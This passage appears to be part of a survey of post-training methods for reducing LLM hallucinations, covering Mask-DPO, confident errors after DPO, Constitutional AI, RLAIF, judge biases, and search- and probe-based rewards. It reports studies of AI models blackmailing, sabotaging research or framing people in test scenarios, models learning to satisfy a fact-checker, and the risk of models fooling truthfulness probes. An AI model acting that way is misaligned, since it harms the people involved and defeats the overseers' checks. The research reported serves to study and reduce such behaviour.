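Mask-DPO itself addresses a different problem. The better of two answers usually still contains some false sentences, and ordinary DPO raises their probability along with the rest. Gu and colleagues therefore compute the margin only from the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one:

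$$\text{margin} = \sum_{\text{true } s \,\in\, y_w} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)} \;-\; \sum_{\text{false } s \,\in\, y_l} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}$$

Each sentence's probability depends on the text before it. On the test questions, ordinary DPO scored 68.4% and masked DPO scored 77.5%, but the checker that produced these scores had also labelled the training sentences. On FActScore, which was not used in training, scores for the same answers rose only from 19.4% to 23.4% with ordinary DPO and to 25.6% with masking.

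Some of the gain comes from writing less. On biographies, a task it was not trained on, the masked model made about half as many false claims as the original (15.2 per text instead of 31.6), but also 28% fewer true ones.

Work from 2026 mostly tries to make the preference labels more accurate. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) labels each answer true or false and uses these labels to correct pairs in which the preferred answer is less factual. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) builds preference pairs for summaries from several automatic checks, none of which is reliable alone.

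### Confident errors after post-training

All of these methods aim to reduce the number of false statements. A false statement also does more damage if the model gives it a high probability, because the usual warning signs then disappear. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted such confident errors before and after post-training. They took five base models with 7 to 14 billion weights and the assistants made from them, and asked each 22,267 trivia and encyclopedia questions with greedy decoding. An error counted as confident if the average probability of the answer's tokens was at least 95%. (The average is a geometric mean, so a four-token answer can qualify with a total probability of only 81%.)

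The first two columns of figures come from the paper's main comparison, and the last two follow from its counts of confident right answers:

| Model | Confident errors: base | Confident errors: assistant | Confident answers that were wrong: base | Confident answers that were wrong: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
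| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, partly because the assistants were confident more often, including when they were right. But a confident answer was also three to ten times as likely to be wrong. Two annotators checked 500 of the errors by hand and confirmed 493, so faulty marking doesn't explain the increase.

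The exact multiples are less reliable, because the paper's tables give different counts for the same models. In a second table, which compares prompt formats, Qwen3 8B has 92 confident errors before post-training and 924 after, a 10-fold increase instead of 35-fold. Chat formatting may explain part of the increase. When Huang and colleagues gave the assistants a question without the usual chat formatting, Mistral's count fell from 1,630 to 864, Qwen's from 924 to 378, and Llama 3 8B's from 637 to 108. These counts were still higher than those of the base models, which were 63, 92 and 18 respectively.

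Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights account for most of the increase. But by their own counts, only about half of the increase remains without the chat format for Mistral, a third for Qwen and a seventh for Llama. The rest appears only with the chat format, though that is how people use these models.

Resampling rarely exposes these errors. When the researchers drew ten new answers at a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral's confident errors and 72.3% of Qwen3 8B's persisted. The right answer appeared in about 7% of Mistral's resamples and 6% of Qwen3 8B's. Some persistence was inevitable, since the test included only answers the model already strongly favoured. Still, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on the assistants. None of the five remedies that don't change the weights, including DoLa and voting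 over samples, removed more than 8.3% of confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers.

### Supervised fine-tuning or DPO?

A comparison of base models with finished assistants can't single out DPO. The developers of Tülu 3 have published a copy of the 8-billion-weight model after every stage, and a separate table in Huang and colleagues' paper follows it:

| Stage completed | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy |
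|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (Llama 3.1 8B) | 63 | 4% | 3.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 2.8 |
| DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.2 |
| Verifiable rewards | 852 | 13% | 1.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning quadrupled confident errors, the largest relative increase. DPO then added 363, the largest absolute increase, and verifiable rewards added another 231. The entropy figures are for the first token, where the choice narrowed from the equivalent of about 38 equally likely options to about 7. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length can't explain the trend.

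For Mistral 7B, answer length does distort the same comparison, making DPO look solely responsible for the confident errors. These fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. But the fine-tuned model answered in full sentences, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official" pulled the average probability below the 95% threshold. With the threshold at 80%, the fine-tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

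### Putting a ceiling on the margin

Huang and colleagues blame the DPO loss, in which the weight $\sigma(-z)$ shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart for as long as it runs. If a pair concerns a fact that the model doesn't know, this can only make the model more confident without teaching it the fact.

The loss alone doesn't prove this, since a margin can also grow while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as it did in the example with −44 and −60. But their measurements fit the explanation. When they trained a Mistral 7B assistant on 3,000 preference pairs for ten passes, confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%.

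Their remedy puts a ceiling on the margin:

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(\min(z,\; M_{\max})\bigr), \qquad M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H}{\ln |V|}\right)$$

Here *z* is again $\beta$ times the margin, *H* is the reference model's entropy at the first token of the answer, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Once *z* reaches the ceiling, the loss stops changing, so the pair has no further effect. The ceiling is lower when *H* is higher.

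With their settings ($M_0 = 3.8$ and $\gamma = 1$) and Mistral's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the ceiling is 3.8 when the reference model is certain and about 2.8 when its entropy is 3. This adjustment is modest, and most of the benefit may come from having a ceiling at all. In a pilot test on 2,000 questions, standard DPO made 153 confident errors, DPO with a fixed ceiling made 142, and DPO with the adjustable ceiling made between 138 and 143, depending on the settings.

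In the table for the ten-pass run, the reduction grew with the amount of training:

| Passes over the data | Standard DPO | With the ceiling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

(An appendix table puts standard DPO at 9.19% after three passes, or about 2,046 errors, but the tables match for the eighth pass.) Accuracy with the ceiling stayed at about 47.6% throughout.

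The 35.3% reduction therefore applies to heavy overtraining, which Huang and colleagues call a stress test. After a single training pass, the reduction ranged from 2.4% to 10.8% across four starting models. Qwen3 8B, whose margins did not grow excessively under standard DPO, did not benefit from the ceiling.

The assistant made 1,615 confident errors before this training began and 1,480 after ten passes with the ceiling. The new loss mostly stops further DPO from adding confident errors, but it removes few of those left by earlier training.

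## Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

RLAIF replaces the human raters in RLHF with a language model. It works well for faults that are visible in the text, such as insults. It is much less effective against factual errors such as a wrong birthday, because the rating model can't reliably identify the correct answer unless it learned the date in training or can look it up.

### Critique and revision

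Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), training an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They started with a model trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. They then wrote 16 principles about harm, which they called a constitution.

Suppose a user asks for the second time why a program won't run, and the model replies, "It fails because you don't read. Try a hobby that needs less thinking." (The example is invented.) In the first stage, the reply goes through these steps:

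1. An added instruction tells the model to identify what was harmful in its last reply. The model writes that it insulted the user and didn't explain the error.
2. Another instruction tells it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The model writes, "Line 12 is missing a closing bracket. That error message is easy to misread."
3. The model critiques and revises the new version in the same way, guided by another principle drawn at random. Bai and colleagues did four rounds per prompt.
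4. Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model on the user's question followed by the revised replies. The insult and the critiques are left out.

Bai and colleagues used about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, three-quarters of them written by a model. To preserve helpfulness, they mixed in the original assistant's replies to ordinary prompts. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. For large models, skipping the critique made hardly any difference.

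### Preference labels from written principles

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answers each prompt twice. Suppose one reply to our user is "As I have already explained, you need a bracket" and the other gives the same advice politely. Another model, the judge, reads the conversation, both replies and a randomly drawn principle. One principle is to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The judge's probabilities for the two replies become the label, say 90% for the polite reply and 10% for the other.

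A reward model learns from these labels much as it does in RLHF. If the label gives the polite reply a probability *q*, and the reward model scores that reply *d* higher than the other, the penalty is

$$L = -q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = q$, which means $d = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. For a label of 90%, the best reward gap is therefore $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. For a label of 100%, no finite gap minimizes the loss, so training would keep widening the gap.

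When Bai and colleagues let the judge reason in writing first, its labels became too confident. The judge usually committed to one reply in its chain of thought, which pushed the label close to 0 or 100%, and the trained assistant then gave more extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% worked better. The ideal result of RLHF multiplies the odds between two replies by $\exp(d/\beta)$, so this limit can make a large difference. With $\beta = 0.2$, a 90% label multiplies the polite reply's odds by $9^5$, or about 59,000, while a 60% label multiplies them by $1.5^5$, or about 7.6.

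The reward model also learnt from about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied part of the feedback. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as usual.

Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm, and it hardly ever dodged a sensitive question. But the comparison favoured the new method, because the workers had been told to prefer replies that explained the assistant's objection over evasive ones. The workers who provided the older labels had probably favoured evasive replies. Training for too long also caused a new kind of odd output, in which the assistant scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

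### AI labels against human labels

A more direct comparison came from Google. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained the smallest PaLM 2 model in two ways, once with human preference labels and once with labels from the largest PaLM 2. Human raters then compared the results with the model before reinforcement learning:

| Measure | Before | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
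| Summaries preferred to the earlier model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the earlier model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences between human and AI labels in the first two rows were not statistically significant. The difference for harmlessness was significant, with 12% of replies harmful after training on AI labels and 24% after training on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

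On summaries, the judge's choice matched the human's 78% of the time, while people agree with each other on this dataset 73% to 77% of the time. But the judge's figure is inflated because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human rater was very confident.

The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with the human choice only 63% of the time, yet raters preferred the summaries of a model trained on its labels 68% of the time. The reward model can still learn the right pattern if the judge's mistakes are random, because random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, while mistakes that all go the same way do not.

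The judge can also score replies directly during training, without a separate reward model. Lee and colleagues prompted it to rate each reply from 1 to 10, then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. With the smallest model as judge, this raised the preference for the trained model's summaries from 68% to 74%. One likely reason is that a fixed reward model is trained on replies the assistant wrote before its own training, so it becomes less reliable as the assistant changes.

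There was weak evidence that training on AI labels instead of human labels reduced hallucination. In one case, the model trained on human labels wrote that a post's author was 20 years old, which the post never mentioned, while the model trained on AI labels did not. But when raters compared 70 pairs of summaries without knowing which model wrote each one, the scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence didn't differ significantly. The summaries from the model trained on AI labels were also sometimes less fluent.

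### A better method or a stronger model?

At the time, many open models were trained first on answers from GPT-3.5 and then on preferences from GPT-4. Any improvement in the second step could therefore have come from the new kind of training or from using a stronger model. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) separated these two effects.

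AI feedback from GPT-4, applied through DPO, improved most models that had been fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, sometimes by more than ten percentage points in win rate. But plain fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the feedback step added little or nothing. GPT-4 also judged the final test, using the same instructions as in training, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences.

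Part of the explanation may be that preference training can only reinforce answers that appear in the pairs. If a weak model writes an excellent answer once in 1,000 attempts, only about one in 500 pairs of its own answers will include such an answer. Constitutional AI's first stage reduces this problem by fine-tuning the model on revised replies, so that it writes polite replies often enough for the judge to reward them.

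Sharma and colleagues measured how well models follow instructions in general, not how often they are hostile or wrong. Their alternative also needs a stronger model to copy, which developers of the most capable models don't have.

### How Anthropic uses AI feedback now

Both comparisons used models now several generations old, but Anthropic still uses versions of both stages. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses it to write conversations and replies and to rank possible responses, and this data can help train later models.

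People still provide some of the preference labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, describes post-training aimed at the values in the constitution and mentions crowd workers who help by selecting preferred answers. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 gives the same account. Neither card states the proportion of human to AI labels.

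Having a model revise its replies before training on them can make a large difference. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had Claude write advice for users facing ethical dilemmas, then review each reply against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on the results and tested it in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in about 1% of cases when the training replies had been rewritten and 19% when they had not, compared with 22% before this training.

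According to Lambert, AI judges began by comparing pairs of answers and now also score answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Scoring with rubrics lets developers use reinforcement learning on tasks that have no answer key.

### What a judge can and cannot recognise

An AI judge can tell from a reply alone whether it is hostile, and can check whether a summary adds a fact because the article is in the judge's prompt. But nothing in "Kalai was born on 3 May" shows whether the date is right, so a judge that doesn't know Kalai's birthday can't assess the claim any better than a human rater who doesn't know it.

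A misconception that the model and the judge share is worse, because training reinforces it. Suppose that, when asked for Australia's capital, the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.50, Canberra 0.45 and other cities 0.05, and the judge prefers Sydney to any other answer with a probability of 60%. With $\beta = 0.2$, training multiplies Sydney's odds by 7.6 and raises its probability to 0.88. More labels from the same judge won't help, because they will have the same bias. A judge from another model family may help, since Tan and colleagues found that consistent errors often differ between models.

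Blind spots can also concern behaviour. In an earlier attempt to fix the same misconduct, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptation. When a model with specific instructions filtered the examples, misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. Filtering with Anthropic's RLHF reward model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this reward model, like Claude, was poor at judging what behaviour was appropriate in such situations.

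A constitution that asks for honesty also doesn't determine how often a model guesses. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without sources, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

### Order, length and self-preference

Judges also have biases that have nothing to do with missing facts. One is a preference for a reply because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues found this mostly in smaller judges, and dealt with it by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. If a judge's real preference is worth *d* and first place is worth *b*, the average is

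$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)\bigr]$$

When the replies are equally good, $d$ is zero and the average is 50%, however strong the bias. But when one reply is better, a strong bias weakens the label by pulling the average toward 50%. With $d = 1$ and $b = 2$, the average is 61%, while an unbiased judge would give 73%.

Swapping the order doesn't control for length. Models trained on either human or AI labels wrote longer replies than the earlier model, and raters may have preferred them partly for their length. In the main experiments, both still outperformed the earlier model after Lee and colleagues corrected for length. On another dataset, which they dropped from the study, neither kind of feedback gave a meaningful improvement after the correction.

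A judge may also favour text from its own model family. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a text more highly when told that Claude wrote it. Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably did, but the difference was less than 0.2 points out of 10 for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The test measured only the effect of the label, so a judge could still prefer its own style in unlabelled text.

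### Rewards from search and claim checking

An AI judge with a search engine can check facts it doesn't know, such as a person's birthday. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) used this idea in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* to train Llama 3.1 8B on questions that need long answers. They ruled out an AI judge without search because even the best models hallucinate when they assess facts.

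Chen and colleagues use VeriScore, which checks an answer claim by claim, as FActScore does, but searches Google for evidence instead of relying on Wikipedia. The original program took about two minutes per answer, far too slow for reinforcement learning, where every new answer needs a score. They cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel.

If *F* of an answer's *T* claims have support, the reward is

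$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot [\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

The first term rewards accuracy. The extra 1 in its denominator discourages very short answers, since one supported claim on its own scores 0.5 and fifty score 0.98. The second term rewards detail. The bracket in the third term is 1 if an AI judge rates the answer better than the original model's, and 0 otherwise.

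That last term matters because true statements can be irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then added many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues tried several combinations of the terms, and also DPO on pairs chosen by the same kind of claim check. These are averages over six sets of questions, with GPT-4o deciding which answers were more helpful:

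| Training | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| DPO on claim-checked pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The version with the most accurate and detailed answers was the least helpful. Chen and colleagues chose the version trained for accuracy and relevance as their main one. It cut unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer and raised supported claims by 23%, without making answers less helpful. Almost a third of its claims still lacked support, and in biographies more than half did.

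VeriScore also produced the test results, though it used different models than in training, and no humans checked the results. The trained model may therefore have learnt partly to write claims that this kind of checker accepts.

Preparing the facts in advance also saves time. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws up a checklist of facts for each question before training and scores answers against it. It also rewards general quality, as Chen and colleagues do, and penalises excessive length.

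### Rewards from a model's internal activity

Checking every claim with a search takes a lot of resources. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the company Goodfire, describes a source of rewards that takes fewer. The rewards come from probes, small programs that learn to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a claim the model has just written is false.

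Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, first labelled claims in Gemma 3 12B's long answers as supported or not, and probes learnt to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma responds to a separate prompt by keeping, retracting or correcting it. Other probes score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning uses those scores as rewards. Gemma itself also provides scores for clarity and relevance.

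The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of every 100 false claims by the original model, training alone prevented 10, and another 13 were corrected or retracted. The other 35 were avoided because the software inserted corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the text that followed more accurate. Without the probes, the trained model would therefore produce only 10% fewer hallucinations. The original model, with the same probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, produced roughly 31% fewer.

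The trained model achieved its 10% while making almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), and Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time. With corrections inserted, the number of claims fell to 59.1. Scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on one general-knowledge exam. In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections led to incoherence by pushing the text too far from anything the model was used to.

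Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards with probes on Gemma's activations for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. When they had Gemma rate its own corrections from 1 to 10 and used those ratings to pick the best of 256, the results were almost 15 percentage points worse than when they used the probes. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about its errors that was missing from its written ratings.

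But the probes caught only 56% of the false claims in the full system, and the model dealt properly with 58% of those. A firmly held misconception is probably harder for a probe to catch than a guess, though the study doesn't report the two separately. Gemini also graded the final answers, so any factual mistakes it makes could affect both the training and the results.

A model trained against a probe could also learn to produce activations that look truthful while its claims stay false. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by computing the rewards from a frozen copy of the original model. After 360 steps, the probes for corrections still worked about as well on the trained model's own activations, but the researchers say longer training might change that.
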